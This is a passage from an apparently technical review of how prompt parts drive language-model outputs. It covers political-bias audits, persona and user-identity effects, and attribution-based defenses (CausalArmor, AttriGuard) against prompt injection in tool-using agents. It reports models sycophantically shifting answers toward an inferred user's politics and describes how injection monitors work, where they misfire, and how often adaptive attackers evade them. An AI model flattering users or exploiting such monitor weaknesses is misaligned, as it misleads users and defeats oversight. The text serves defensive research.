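An auditor would conclude that the prompt matters almost as much as the choice of model if they measured originality, but that it hardly matters if they counted the ideas in the same replies. Haase and colleagues point out that none of their prompts asked for a particular number of ideas. A prompt that asked for exactly five would presumably have changed the second result a great deal.

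The 36.4% also depends on which prompts Haase and colleagues chose. Four of the ten made only minor changes to the basic request, such as new phrasing or spelling mistakes, and scored about the same as the original. Much of the prompt effect came from more ambitious prompts, including one that told the model it was the most creative person on the planet. They calculated the confidence interval for this share, 35.8 to 37.1%, by resampling replies to the same ten prompts, so ten other prompts could give a share well outside it.

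Auditors usually study one model at a time, so they can exclude the model row. The prompt's share is then the sum of the prompt and combination rows divided by the sum of the remaining rows, including those two. On average over the 12 models, this share is 82% for originality and 31% for the number of ideas. The run-to-run share of originality would probably be higher if ideas were scored individually, because each reply's score is an average over many ideas, more than 150 for some models.

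The effect in the combination row is visible in the rankings. Grok 4.1 ranked first with the creative-person prompt but fell as low as 11th with others, while Gemini 3 Pro ranked first or second with every prompt. A prompt effect measured on one model may therefore be much weaker on another.

### Testing whether the replies changed at all

Sometimes the auditor has no score in mind and wants to know whether an edit changed a black-box model's replies in any way. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, give a test that needs only the replies themselves:

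1. Draw *k* replies to the original prompt and *k* to the edited one.
2. Convert each reply into an embedding, here a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Calculate the similarity of every pair of original replies, and of every pair with one original and one edited reply.
3. Measure how much these two sets of similarities differ, for example with the JSD.
4. Mix all 2*k* replies together, split them at random into two groups of *k*, and repeat the measurement. Do this B times.

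If the edit had no effect, the labels "original" and "edited" are arbitrary, and the real split should look like the random ones. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random splits with at least the observed difference) / (1 + B)

If 19 of 999 random splits differ at least as much as the real one, p is 20/1,000, or 0.02. The random splits need no further model calls. With only three replies to each prompt, a test that goes through every split can't give a p below 0.05, because there are only 20 ways to divide six replies into two labelled groups of three.

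Rauba and colleagues tried the test on a medical question by adding instructions such as "Act as a comedian". On GPT-4, the comedian instruction had an effect size of 0.32, which was statistically significant, and the doctor instruction had an effect size of 0.22, which was not. Even the 0.22 isn't close to zero, because two small samples of replies never match exactly. An effect size is therefore hard to interpret until the auditor knows what effect size to expect from an edit that changes nothing about the model's behavior.

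In *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, Rauba and colleagues apply the same idea to every word of a prompt. They replace each word with others that have similar embeddings, compare the replies, and color the words by the size of the effect. The comparison uses the energy distance:

energy distance = 2 × (average distance between an original and an edited reply) − (average distance between two original replies) − (average distance between two edited replies)

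The colors show which words scored highest, but even the highest scores may be noise. In the clinical example, none of the top five words had a significant effect. The method also averages the p-values over the replacement words, and an average of p-values isn't a valid p-value.

The test can miss important changes. "Pay $100" and "pay $1,000" would have very similar embeddings, so an auditor of a payment agent should compare the amounts directly. With enough replies, the test may also detect the effect of a harmless paraphrase, so auditors should still check a significant result against a comparison edit.

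### How many runs a 10-point change needs

When the behavior is an action, each run either shows it or doesn't, and the auditor can calculate in advance how many runs are needed. Suppose an agent passes on a stranger's phone number in 20% of runs without an injected line and in 30% with it. With 10 runs of each version, the standard error of the difference is 19 percentage points, almost twice the 10-point effect. With 100 runs of each, it is 6 points. The observed difference would then have to be about 12 points to be significant at the 5% level, and the chance of seeing one that large is only 38%.

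For an 80% chance of detecting the change, the number of runs per version is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)<sup>2</sup> × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)<sup>2</sup>

where *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the two rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% chance.

| Change in the action's rate | Runs per version |
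|---|---|
| 5% to 15% | 138 |
| 20% to 30% | 291 |
| 45% to 55% | 389 |

Testing many parts raises the number of runs needed, because at the 5% level about one in twenty parts with no effect will look significant. The simplest correction, which Rauba and colleagues recommend as a default, is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. Detecting the change from 20% to 30% then takes 493 runs per version for ten parts. For 200 sentences, it takes 751 runs per version, or about 151,000 calls in total. Using the log-probability of a fixed response as the score would take 201 calls.

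All these runs use one email, so they measure the line's effect on that email only. To learn about its effect on emails in general, the auditor needs to run many emails, each once with the line in the prompt and once without it, or more often to average over repeated runs. Comparing the two versions email by email removes much of the noise that comes from differences between emails. Wang gives figures for a similar case, in which two language models each solve about half of the same 164 programming problems. If the analysis ignores that the problems are the same, the gap between the models must reach 11 points to be significant. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this threshold to 8 points, and averaging over repeated runs as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

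Wording adds noise that repeated runs of the same wording can't remove. Suppose an auditor compares two kinds of system prompt, writes the wordings of each kind separately, and finds that harmless rewording shifts the action's rate with a standard deviation of 5 points. With one wording of each kind, the difference between the two rates has a standard deviation of 7 points from wording alone, no matter how many runs the auditor adds. Three wordings of each kind can't give an 80% chance of detecting a change from 20% to 30% at any number of runs. Nineteen wordings of each kind with 20 runs each (380 runs per kind) would give that chance, as would 291 wordings of each kind with one run each.

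## System prompts and user signals in political answers

A variance analysis of political answers can give opposite results depending on whether the prompts differ only in wording or give completely different instructions. In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) gave models political personas and found that the system prompt explained about 90% of the variance in the models' scores, while the choice of model explained less than 3%. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) only reworded an instruction and found that the choice of model explained more than 90% of the variance on most scales, while the wording explained about 2% at most.

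Both groups used 8values, an online quiz with 70 political statements. The model marks how much it agrees with each one, and the quiz converts the answers into scores from 0 to 100 on four axes: economic, diplomatic, government (liberty versus authority) and society (progress versus tradition).

### Twelve personas and a baseline

Bućan and colleagues wrote 12 system prompts of 70 to 250 words, each describing a political persona for the model to adopt. Three personas are economically left-wing, three economically right-wing, three socially libertarian and three socially authoritarian. Each set runs from moderate to extreme, and the most extreme left-wing persona regards all wealth as structural theft. A thirteenth prompt had no political content. Seven commercial models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered the 70-item quiz ten times under each prompt, for a total of 63,700 answers.

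Eta squared is the share of variance that an analysis of variance assigns to one factor:

eta squared of a factor = [the sum, over all scores, of (mean score for that level of the factor − overall mean)<sup>2</sup>] / [the sum, over all scores, of (score − overall mean)<sup>2</sup>]

In a balanced design like this one, it estimates the factor's first-order index, with all 13 system prompts equally common.

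| Source of variance | Economic axis | Society axis |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 88.2% | 93.1% |
| Model | 2.5% | 0.7% |
| Combination of prompt and model | 8.4% | 5.1% |
| Left over | 1.0% | 1.1% |

The system prompt's share was 91.8% on the diplomatic axis and 95.6% on the government axis. The remainder is small because each score evidently combines the answers to a whole quiz. Chance variation in single answers mostly cancels out, and differences between statements don't add variation between runs, since every run contains the same 70 statements.

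### What the design builds in

Bućan and colleagues caution that the system prompt's share is high partly because they chose personas that span the political range. Thirteen prompts from ordinary customer-service products would presumably have produced a much lower share.

The system prompt was also the only part of the input that varied, since the statements never changed and no user revealed anything about themselves. An auditor of a single model can leave out the model row, which raises the system prompt's share to 99% on both axes. But that share would have been high even if the personas had moved the scores by only a few points, as long as run-to-run variation was much smaller.

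The movement in points is therefore more informative. The models averaged 8 points from the left end of the economic axis under the most extreme left-wing persona, and 11 points from the right end under the most extreme right-wing one. Switching between these personas moves the score by about 80 points out of 100. Because the prompts told the models what to believe, this shows that the models play an assigned role thoroughly.

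Longer prompts might have moved the scores for reasons unrelated to politics. To check this, Bućan and colleagues gave DeepSeek a neutral persona about as long as the extreme political ones. It moved the scores by 3.9 points, compared with an average of 37.8 for the extreme political ones. They didn't repeat this on the other six models, and they used only one wording of each persona.

The paper argues that the prompt's high share of the variation in answers is built into the study's design but the model's low share is not, because the model's share would have been larger if the models had resisted the personas. The models could have resisted and didn't, but all the shares are fractions of the same total, so widening the range of personas lowers the model's share even if the models differ from each other as much as before.

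The values in the combination row are three to seven times as large as those in the model row, so the models differ more in how they respond to personas than in their average position. Across the 12 personas, Kimi K2 moved an average of 33 points from its baseline and DeepSeek moved 24.

In a follow-up, Bućan and colleagues used four personas that each combined an economic position with a position on government authority. These prompts didn't mention the society axis, yet each model's score on that axis varied by 32 to 62 points across the personas. Scores on the economic axis varied by 50 to 83 points. The quiz may cause some of the variation on the society axis, because its statements can count toward several axes. The rest of the variation would mean that an operator's prompt about one subject can slant answers about another.

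### Ten rewordings of one instruction

Sakhawat and colleagues gave seven models three political tests: 8values, the Political Compass and SapplyValues. They placed one of ten short instructions before each statement, such as "What is your opinion on the following proposition:" or "Give your verdict on the following proposition:". The statements and the rest of the prompt stayed the same, and no model received a persona.

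The main table puts the model's share between 90% and 98% and the wording's share between 0.4% and 1.7%. A fuller appendix table gives somewhat different figures and includes an exception, the authority axis of SapplyValues, where the model explains 73% and the wording 1%. The remaining 26% could be run-to-run variation or a tendency of different models to react differently to the same wording. The design can't separate these because each model took each test only once per wording.

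The Political Compass scores show why the model's share is usually so large. Each model's economic score had a standard deviation of only 0.1 to 0.4 points across rewordings of the instruction, while the models' averages ranged from −6.3 to 3.0. Grok 4.1 Fast, the only model with an average right of center, accounts for nearly three quarters of the variance between models. Without it, the model's share would still be about 96%, because the rewordings had so little effect.

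Both studies can be right because eta squared compares the differences between models with whatever else the researchers varied. In Sakhawat and colleagues' main sample of 26 models, the average scores on the 8values economic axis have a standard deviation of about 6 points, which is a variance of about 36. If the prompts in a study add a standard deviation of *s* points, and we ignore interactions and noise,

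model's share = 36 / (36 + *s*<sup>2</sup>)

The values of *s* below are invented:

| Prompts in the study | *s* | Model's share | Prompt's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewordings of one line | 0.5 | 99% | 1% |
| Mildly slanted prompts | 6 | 50% | 50% |
| Extreme personas | 30 | 4% | 96% |

The models differ from each other by the same amount in every row. The shares also depend on how often each prompt occurs. If only 1 prompt in 100 contained an extreme persona, with left and right balanced, the prompt variance would fall from 900 to 9 and the model's share would rise from 4% to 80%. The injected line's index similarly fell when injections became rare. Bućan and colleagues published their raw answers, so an auditor can recalculate the shares with weights that fit a particular product.

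*Stable Personas* (2026) varied the assigned persona, the model and the wording of the prompt in a single study, though not one about politics. The persona explained about 90% of the variance, the model less than 3% and the wording less than 1%.

### When the ranking changes

Which of these factors matters most also depends on the subject. In *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, Crainic, Yee and Koh used six models as stand-ins for survey respondents on three questions from a 2024 American election survey. On gun control, the framing of the question explained 16% of the variance and the choice of model explained 6.5%. On the other two questions, the choice of model mattered most.

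The mix of models can also affect how much the model and the persona each influence behavior. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) analyzed simulated groups whose members ran on different models. When each group mixed two models, the model explained 10% of the variance in a measure of commenting activity and the persona explained 9%. With four models, the model explained 32% and the persona 6%.

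Kamal, Prakash and colleagues, in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, found that phrasing can significantly influence scores on the Political Compass and 8values. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reports significant effects of language, instruction phrasing and answer format for most models. These findings don't necessarily contradict Sakhawat and colleagues, because a statistically significant effect can still account for a small share of the variance. But an auditor can't tell from the ten English instructions what would happen if an operator translated the whole prompt.

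### The default prompt

An audit of political bias usually takes the model's answers without any persona or user information as its baseline. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested whether this default is neutral. They gave six models 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans disagree strongly, and added one line about who was asking. They counted the questions on which each model's answers were closer to those of Democrats.

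| Person asking | Questions on which the model is closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| Not stated | 70–77% |
| University researcher | Within 5 points of the default |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

By leave-one-out scores, the line about a progressive Democrat has a much smaller effect than the line about a conservative Republican. One possible reason is that the models respond to an unidentified asker much as they do to a progressive one. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models what the asker wanted to hear, the models chose the Democrats' preferred answer 75% of the time under the default prompt and 87% of the time for the progressive asker. When asked to describe the default asker, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic in 94% of replies. Models are poor at explaining their own behavior, and Törnberg and Schimmel treat these replies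 only as evidence of how models interpret the prompt.

All of Sakhawat and colleagues' prompts told the model that it was answering a survey for academic research, so their results may not apply to a deployed assistant talking to a customer.

A model's starting position also affects comparisons between personas. In Bućan and colleagues' study, the extreme right-wing persona moved the models 52 points on average and the left-wing one 38 points. Most models started on the left, so they had further to move right, and the left-wing persona brought them slightly closer to its end of the economic axis than the right-wing persona did to the opposite end. They conclude that models don't follow right-wing prompts more readily than left-wing ones.

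That explanation works for the economic personas but less well for the social ones. The extreme authoritarian persona moved the models 49 points, compared with 26 for the libertarian one, and brought them closer to its end of the society axis, 17 points away compared with 27. Distance alone can't explain why the authoritarian persona did better on both measures, although it may simply have been written more effectively.

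### Persona, identity and opinion in one design

Bućan and colleagues varied only the system prompt, and Törnberg and Schimmel varied only what the model knew about the user. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, varied both. They used 450 short news items that contain evidence for both sides of a policy question. In one item, stricter air-quality standards raise investment in renewable energy by 22% and factories' compliance costs by 12%. The model had to comment on each item in up to 200 words.

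The prompt could also contain a political persona for the model, a description of the user's political group, and a first-person opinion from the user. The personas and groups came from a typology of Americans by the Pew Research Center, a polling organization, and include "Outsider Left" and "Faith and Flag Conservatives". Three models judged each comment on a scale from −10 (left) to +10 (right), and the output score was the average of their scores. Fu and colleagues tested 13 models without personas and five of those with personas as well. Two of the judges were among the 13, so they also scored their own comments, but neither was among the five.

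The table gives the shares of variance in the score for those five. The last column shows roughly what the persona's share would be if the scores had been averaged over all the news items before the variance was divided up.

| Model | System persona | User's identity | User's opinion | All interactions | Left over | Persona, after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 24.9% | 6.4% | 5.7% | 1.9% | 61.1% | 64% |
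| Llama 3.3 70B | 21.2% | 4.2% | 6.0% | 4.7% | 64.0% | 59% |
| Qwen3-32B | 20.7% | 13.1% | 4.5% | 3.6% | 58.2% | 50% |
| o4-mini | 11.2% | 14.5% | 6.9% | 5.4% | 62.0% | 29% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 11.2% | 12.3% | 6.6% | 3.6% | 66.4% | 33% |

The persona was the largest factor for three models. The user's identity mattered more for o4-mini and slightly more for Mistral.

Fu and colleagues attribute the remaining 58 to 66% to differences between items, since some news stories lead to more left-wing comments than others. It probably also reflects disagreement among the judges and the personas' larger effect on some stories than on others. The quiz scores in Bućan and colleagues' study don't include differences between items, which is one reason their 88% is so much higher than 24.9%. The two studies also used different personas. Fu and colleagues used only one left-wing, one centrist and one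 right-wing persona.

### Stance and size of the shift

Fu and colleagues also measured how much user information shifted the model's score. They took the absolute difference between the scores with and without user information, using the same system persona for both. The system persona explained between 0.1% and 1.3% of the variance in this difference.

So the system prompt matters a great deal for one output score and hardly at all for the other. Simple algebra explains why. If P is the effect of the system persona, U the effect of the user's information and I their interaction,

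score without user information = average + P

score with user information = average + P + U + I

shift = U + I

Subtracting the baseline removes the persona's effect, P, however large it is. Suppose a model scores −5 with a left-wing persona and +4 with a right-wing one, and a conservative user adds 3 points with either persona. The scores with that user are −2 and +7. The stance still differs by 9 points between the personas, but the shift from baseline is 3 points for both.

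Operators can use the stance to check whether the system prompt sets the general slant of the answers. They can use the shift to check whether a persona will stop users from pulling the answers toward their own views, and the low figure suggests that it won't.

The 1.3% is weaker evidence than it seems. The analysis pooled the left-wing, centrist and right-wing personas and compared them to runs without a persona. If one persona made a model easier to move and another made it harder, the two effects could cancel out. The analysis also ignored direction, so a persona that turned a 3-point shift to the right into a 3-point shift to the left would appear to have no effect. If the analysis includes runs without any user information, where the shift is zero by definition, those runs increase the shares of identity and opinion.

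The interactions in the stance analysis are better evidence because they keep the personas separate and preserve direction. The interaction between persona and identity explains 0.7% of the variance for DeepSeek and 4.2% for o4-mini. For o4-mini, that is more than a quarter of the 14.5% that identity explains by itself, so the persona seems to affect how the model responds to the user's identity.

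Absolute values also complicate Fu and colleagues' finding that the effects of a user's identity and opinion are less than additive. Giving the model both shifted the score by 3.8 to 7.1 points on average, depending on the model, while the separate shifts added up to 6.6 to 10.5 points. But if identity moves an answer 4 points to the right and opinion moves it 3 points to the left, additive effects give a combined shift of 1 point, while the absolute values add up to 7. The combined shift was also smaller than the sum when identity and opinion agreed, and those cases avoid most of this problem. Random error in the scores could still explain part of the gap, because each absolute value counts error as movement.

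### Content and position

Models that responded strongly to a user's identity tended to respond weakly to a stated opinion. Fu and colleagues measured each model's response as the gap between its average shifts for right-wing and left-wing users. For Kimi K2.5, the gap was 15.8 points for identity and −5.2 for opinion, so the model moved away from the stated opinion. For Llama 3.3 70B, the gap was 4.6 for identity and 10.3 for opinion. Across the 13 models, the rank correlation between the identity and opinion gaps was −0.76.

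Fu and colleagues put the user's identity in the system prompt and the opinion in the user's message, so the difference may come from where the information appeared rather than what it was. Because of this confound, a model that gives more weight to system prompts would appear to respond more to identity. Laddha and colleagues' experiments with conflicting instructions showed that position can matter even when the words are the same.

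Fu and colleagues therefore moved each signal to the other position, using two models and 30 news items. They analyzed the results with a sign-flip test, which calculates how often an average shift this large would occur if each item's shift were equally likely to go either way.

| Model and signal | *p* in the original position | *p* in the other position |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, user's identity | 0.00006 (system prompt) | 0.00002 (user's message) |
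| Llama 3.3 70B, user's opinion | 0.000006 (user's message) | 0.00002 (system prompt) |

Both signals still worked after the move, so position can't be the whole explanation. But the published results of this check include p-values and not effect sizes, and a signal could lose half its effect and still be highly significant. Fu and colleagues also moved only the signal that each model was already known to respond to. They would have needed to test Qwen's response to an opinion in the system prompt as well to show that it really responds more to identity than to opinion.

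A complete version of this test would be feasible. The main experiment without personas took 13,500 calls per model, for 30 versions of each of the 450 items. Eleven of those versions contain a single signal (nine identities and two opinions). Running them again with the positions swapped would add 4,950 calls per model, and an analysis of variance could then estimate how much of the variation comes from content, position and their interaction.

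The identity descriptions also contain opinions, a problem that moving the text wouldn't fix. The description of Faith and Flag Conservatives includes their strong preference for military strength over diplomacy and their desire to restrict abortion. A model that comments on military spending for such a user therefore doesn't need to guess the user's view from a label. Törnberg and Schimmel's test better isolates the effect of a label because their line gives only an ideology and a party. That line still shifted all six models strongly.

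Where the identity appears also affects how an auditor divides the prompt into parts. When Fu and colleagues used both a persona and an identity, they put both in the system prompt. An assistant that stores facts about its users could also put those facts there, alongside the operator's instructions. An auditor who deleted the whole system prompt would remove both the instructions and the user's profile, and might blame the operator for an effect that came from the profile.

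### Fixed answers and model judges

Quiz answers are easy to score, but they can exaggerate a prompt's effect. Without a persona, the models in Bućan and colleagues' study chose "neutral" for 38% of statements on average, ranging from 6% for Gemini to 82% for Qwen. Under the extreme left-wing persona, the average fell to 2%. Part of the shift therefore comes from models that answered "neutral" until the prompt assigned them a side. Bućan and colleagues acknowledge that a written answer might have contained reservations that a single label leaves out. To check whether the format hides refusals, they gave DeepSeek, but no other model, an explicit option to refuse, which it used in only 5 of 420 answers.

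Small changes to the answer scale can also affect a model's political answers. In *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (2026), labeling both ends of the scale with words moved the differences between simulated political groups toward the human pattern in all six comparisons.

An average can also hide changes in the answers. If one prompt makes a model always choose "neutral" and another makes it split evenly between "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree", the average is the same. *The Unsampled Truth* (2026) avoids this by measuring the distance between whole distributions of answers, using 3,125 versions of the prompt for each model and question. The distance depends on how much probability has to move along the scale, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. With *N* versions,

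total variation = (1/*N*) × the sum, over all pairs of versions, of (distance between their answers)<sup>2</sup>

Applying the same formula within each group of versions that share a component, such as a persona, gives the variation that the component doesn't explain. If repeated runs of each version always produced the same answer, the result would be ordinary eta squared.

A quiz score may also be a poor guide to a model's behavior on other tasks. Sakhawat and colleagues had their 26 models rate the political bias of news articles and found no significant relationship between the quiz scores and the errors in these ratings. With only 26 models, they could have missed a weak relationship.

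Free-text comments are closer to what users see, but someone has to score them. When the prompt contained no user information, Fu and colleagues' three judges ranked the comments almost identically (correlations of at least 0.91). They agreed much less about how the comments shifted when the prompt contained both the user's identity and opinion (correlations of 0.38 to 0.76). On 100 such comments, the judges' average had a correlation of 0.63 with human ratings, accounting for about 40% of the variance in those ratings.

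One published example suggests that the judges can give scores that are too extreme. For a conservative user, Llama wrote that strict air-quality rules are well-intentioned but can burden small businesses, and suggested balancing the environment and the local economy. The judges gave this response an average score of +8.5, in a range reserved for comments that explicitly prioritize right-leaning values.

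If a judge exaggerates every score equally, the shares of variance don't change, but random errors increase the leftover variance and lower every other share. Three judges scored each comment, so an auditor could treat the judge as another factor and calculate how much of the 58 to 66% comes from their disagreement.

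## User requests against injected text in tool-using agents

Attribution can also serve as a safeguard. Before an agent sends money or an email, a monitoring program can measure which part of the prompt the action depends on, and intervene if that part came from an untrusted source. The audits of political answers covered hundreds of prompts after the fact, but a safeguard must judge one proposed action from a single prompt within a few seconds.

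A more obvious approach is to scan incoming text for instructions. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) found that such detectors had false alarm rates from 0% to over 90% on harmless tool results. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% of the harmless tool results in AgentDojo, a set of simulated agent tasks in banking, travel, workplace chat and office work. Those flags would have stopped 69.1% of the tasks. Horizon-Labs and Wolf Defender flagged less than 1% of the same results, so frequent false alarms aren't inevitable. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also argues that detectors learn what known attacks look like and often miss unfamiliar ones. An attribution safeguard instead measures the text's effect on the agent's action.

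### CausalArmor's comparison

In February 2026, researchers at Google and Seoul National University described a safeguard of this kind in *CausalArmor*. It runs only when the agent proposes a privileged action, such as sending a message or writing a file, and the prompt contains untrusted text. For a proposed action Y and a prompt part X, it computes the leave-one-out score in log-probability:

Δ<sub>X</sub> = log P(Y | full prompt) − log P(Y | prompt without X)

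X is either the user's request (U) or one tool result (S). CausalArmor divides each score by |Y|, the number of tokens in the action, because longer actions tend to have larger differences in log-probability. It then flags a tool result if

Δ<sub>S</sub>/|Y| > Δ<sub>U</sub>/|Y| − τ

The operator sets the margin τ. At the default of zero, CausalArmor flags every tool result that supports the action more than the user's request does. A larger τ makes it flag more tool results.

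Suppose the agent proposes a 20-token payment whose log-probability is −2 with the full prompt, −12 without the user's request and −32 without one of the emails. The request scores 10, or 0.5 per token, and the email scores 30, or 1.5 per token, so CausalArmor flags the email. Dividing both scores by 20 doesn't change which is higher, so it affects the decision only when τ isn't zero. It doesn't correct for the length of the email.

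Commercial models often don't return the probability of a chosen action, so a smaller open model, Gemma 3 12B, computes the scores. Scoring five tool results takes seven versions of the prompt (the full prompt, one without the request, and five that each omit a different tool result), which the model can process in one batch. Liu and colleagues' evidence for stand-in models came from question answering within one model family, so *CausalArmor* tested several stand-ins on injections. With Gemini 3 Pro as the agent, the defense caught most attacks when the stand-in had more than 8 billion parameters and nearly all when it had more than 12 billion. These stand-ins were therefore good enough to trigger the defense, though their scores may still differ from Gemini's.

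Since leave-one-out scores can miss redundant parts, *CausalArmor* suggests that future versions could test groups of tool results together.

### What happens after a flag

When a tool result is flagged, another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rewrites it to remove instructions and keep the facts needed for the user's request. The software also replaces the agent's later reasoning with a placeholder, because the agent may already have included the injected instruction in its plan. The agent then chooses an action again. Without the placeholder, the average attack success rate rose from 0.29% to 1.75%.

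The most demanding test used DoomArena, with 115 customer-service tasks for an online shop. The attacker is another language model, which can read the conversation and alter the product database. The results for Gemini 3 Pro were:

| Defense | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 73.6% | 1.00 |
| Repeating the user's request | 72.7% | 65.0% | 1.06 |
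| PIGuard (a text detector) | 5.6% | 55.1% | 1.16 |
| CausalArmor | 3.7% | 71.0% | 1.38 |

The last two columns cover runs without attacks. PIGuard stopped nearly as many attacks as CausalArmor, but it lowered the agent's score on ordinary work by 18 percentage points, while CausalArmor lowered it by less than three. The test doesn't show whether customers still got what they wanted during an attack, because the attacker could delete information that the task required.

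On AgentDojo, CausalArmor kept attack success at or below 0.62% for three agents and three types of attack. The drop in ordinary tasks completed was larger for the stronger agents, from 89.4% to 82.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 92.8% to 86.6% for Gemini 3 Pro.

PromptArmor, which uses a language model to clean tool results without computing attributions, let 0.1 to 0.3% of attacks succeed on Gemini 3 Pro. But the agent it protected completed only 77.3% of ordinary tasks and took 1.78 times as long as the undefended agent, compared with 1.22 times for CausalArmor. Much of CausalArmor's protection therefore seems to come from the rewriting, and attribution mainly helps by identifying when the rewriting can be skipped.

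*CausalArmor* also proves an upper bound on the risk over a whole task:

P(at least one attack succeeds) ≤ *T* × *M* × *e*<sup>−(β + γ)</sup>

*T* is the number of steps and *M* is the number of possible malicious actions. β is the authorized action's smallest lead, in log-probability, over any malicious action when the rewritten text is absent, and γ is the extra lead it has when that text is present. If the total lead is β + γ, each malicious action has a probability of at most *e*<sup>−(β + γ)</sup>, and adding these up over actions and steps gives the bound. With ten steps, five malicious actions and a total lead of 10, the bound is 0.002. With a total lead of 3, it is 2.5, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. The proof assumes that both leads are positive, which the experiments support only indirectly. The bound doesn't cover how often CausalArmor flags harmless results.

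### Testing whether a tool call survives

Deleting a tool result removes its facts along with any instructions. AttriGuard, which He and colleagues released in March 2026, tries to remove only the text's power to direct the agent. The quantity they would ideally measure is

control effect = log P(tool call | original tool results) − log P(tool call | tool results that inform but can't direct)

This is the leave-one-out subtraction with a rewritten text in place of a missing one. He and colleagues can't compute it exactly, because no rewriting separates facts from directions perfectly and many commercial models don't reveal the probabilities. AttriGuard approximates it in four steps:

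1. The agent proposes a tool call after reading the original tool results.
2. A helper model rewrites those results. It turns structured data into ordinary sentences and commands into reports, so that "send the report" becomes a statement that the text asks for the report to be sent.
3. The same agent reads the rewritten results, with the same user request and the same record of its earlier actions, and proposes tool calls again.
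4. The original call survives if the new proposals include the same tool with the same arguments. If only the arguments differ, another model judges whether the call still fits the user's task. If the call doesn't survive, AttriGuard blocks it and gives the agent a warning.

The record of earlier actions stays fixed because two independent runs could diverge for harmless reasons. The agent works from the original tool results, and the rewritten ones are used only for the test. When He and colleagues made GPT-4.1-mini work from the rewritten results instead, it completed 61.8% of ordinary tasks, down from 70.6%. When they rewrote only the structured data and left commands unchanged, it completed 76.5%, but 12.2% of attacks succeeded.

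The next table gives AgentDojo results for two of the four agents. The attack figures are averages over four types of fixed attack, and the running times are from one of those types. CaMeL, an alternative defense, plans the agent's actions before it reads any outside text.

| Agent | Defense | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed | Seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 16.9% | 57.6% | 11 |
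| Gemini 2.5 Flash | CaMeL | 0% | 38.0% | 165 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | AttriGuard | 0% | 67.4% | 32 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | None | 15.5% | 59.8% | 14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | CaMeL | 0% | 37.0% | 105 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | AttriGuard | 0% | 54.4% | 41 |

AttriGuard is much faster than CaMeL and interferes far less with ordinary tasks. Gemini's apparent improvement was only nine of 92 tasks and may be partly due to chance. Llama lost about 20 percentage points on travel tasks, which can require up to 18 tool calls. AttriGuard tests each call separately, so longer tasks give it more chances to block a legitimate one.

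He et al. left out 62 of AgentDojo's 944 attack cases. In some, the attack needed no tool call. In the others, the user had explicitly told the agent to follow outside text, for example by asking it to complete a to-do list in a file. The user has asked for every item on such a list, whoever wrote it, so a call based on an item can pass the test. He et al. regard the attribution as correct in these cases, but attribution can't verify that the list is genuine.

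Attackers may adapt to scores like these. He and colleagues tested AttriGuard against an automated attacker that did so, and the attacker succeeded in 6.6% of cases on Gemini and 9.8% on Llama.

### One account number, two sources

CausalArmor's rule is based on the assumption that the user's request normally supports a legitimate action more than any tool result does. In August 2026, Ahad and colleagues tested that assumption by changing the source of a needed value without changing what the user had authorized.

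The first analysis covered 29 privileged actions in harmless benchmark tasks. The user's request outweighed the tool results in 75% of cases when the user had supplied the needed value, but in only 17% when the agent had to look it up. The sample is small (the 95% interval for the gap runs from 16 to 94 points), and the tasks differ in many other ways.

They therefore built 24 matched cases, six for each of four actions: sending money, sending an email, adding someone to a calendar event and adding someone to a workplace chat. In one version of each case, the user's message contains the needed value, such as Alice's account number, and in the other, a legitimate tool returns it. The action, its intended effect and the user's permission are the same in both versions.

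Ahad and colleagues scored each action as the support from the user's request minus the support from untrusted text, so a lower score was a stronger sign of an attack. They computed the scores with two models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 12B. They also scored an unauthorized version of each action, such as a payment to Mallory instead of Alice.

| Measurement | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Cases that moved toward "attack" when a tool supplied the value | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
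| Average change in score from that move | −1.18 | −1.01 |
| Average score of the unauthorized action compared with the authorized one | −0.53 | −0.46 |
| Cases in which the harmless move had the larger effect | 23 of 24 | 14 of 24 |

Unauthorized actions scored worse on average, so the score contains information about attacks. But moving an account number into a tool result had a larger average effect than replacing the recipient, even though the move didn't change what the user had permitted. With Gemma, the case-by-case comparison was much closer than the averages suggest.

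With Llama, the move lowered the user's support by 0.43 and raised the tool's support by 0.75, which together make up the 1.18. Almost all of the change (99.7% for Llama and 96.4% for Gemma) came from the value that had moved. A single value can matter this much because a model that can't see it has to guess. If the model guesses an eight-digit account number one digit at a time, the log-probability of the correct number is 8 × log(1/10), or about −18. Deleting the only tool result that contains the number therefore reduces the payment's probability to almost zero, whether the number belongs to Alice or to Mallory.

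In all these comparisons, Ahad and colleagues chose the unauthorized action and had the models score it. An injection that actually takes over an agent might leave a stronger trace, so the results don't estimate how often CausalArmor would miss a successful attack.

### Choosing a threshold

A safeguard has to turn the score into a decision. Ahad and colleagues tried every possible threshold on 48 authorized and 48 unauthorized actions from the matched cases.

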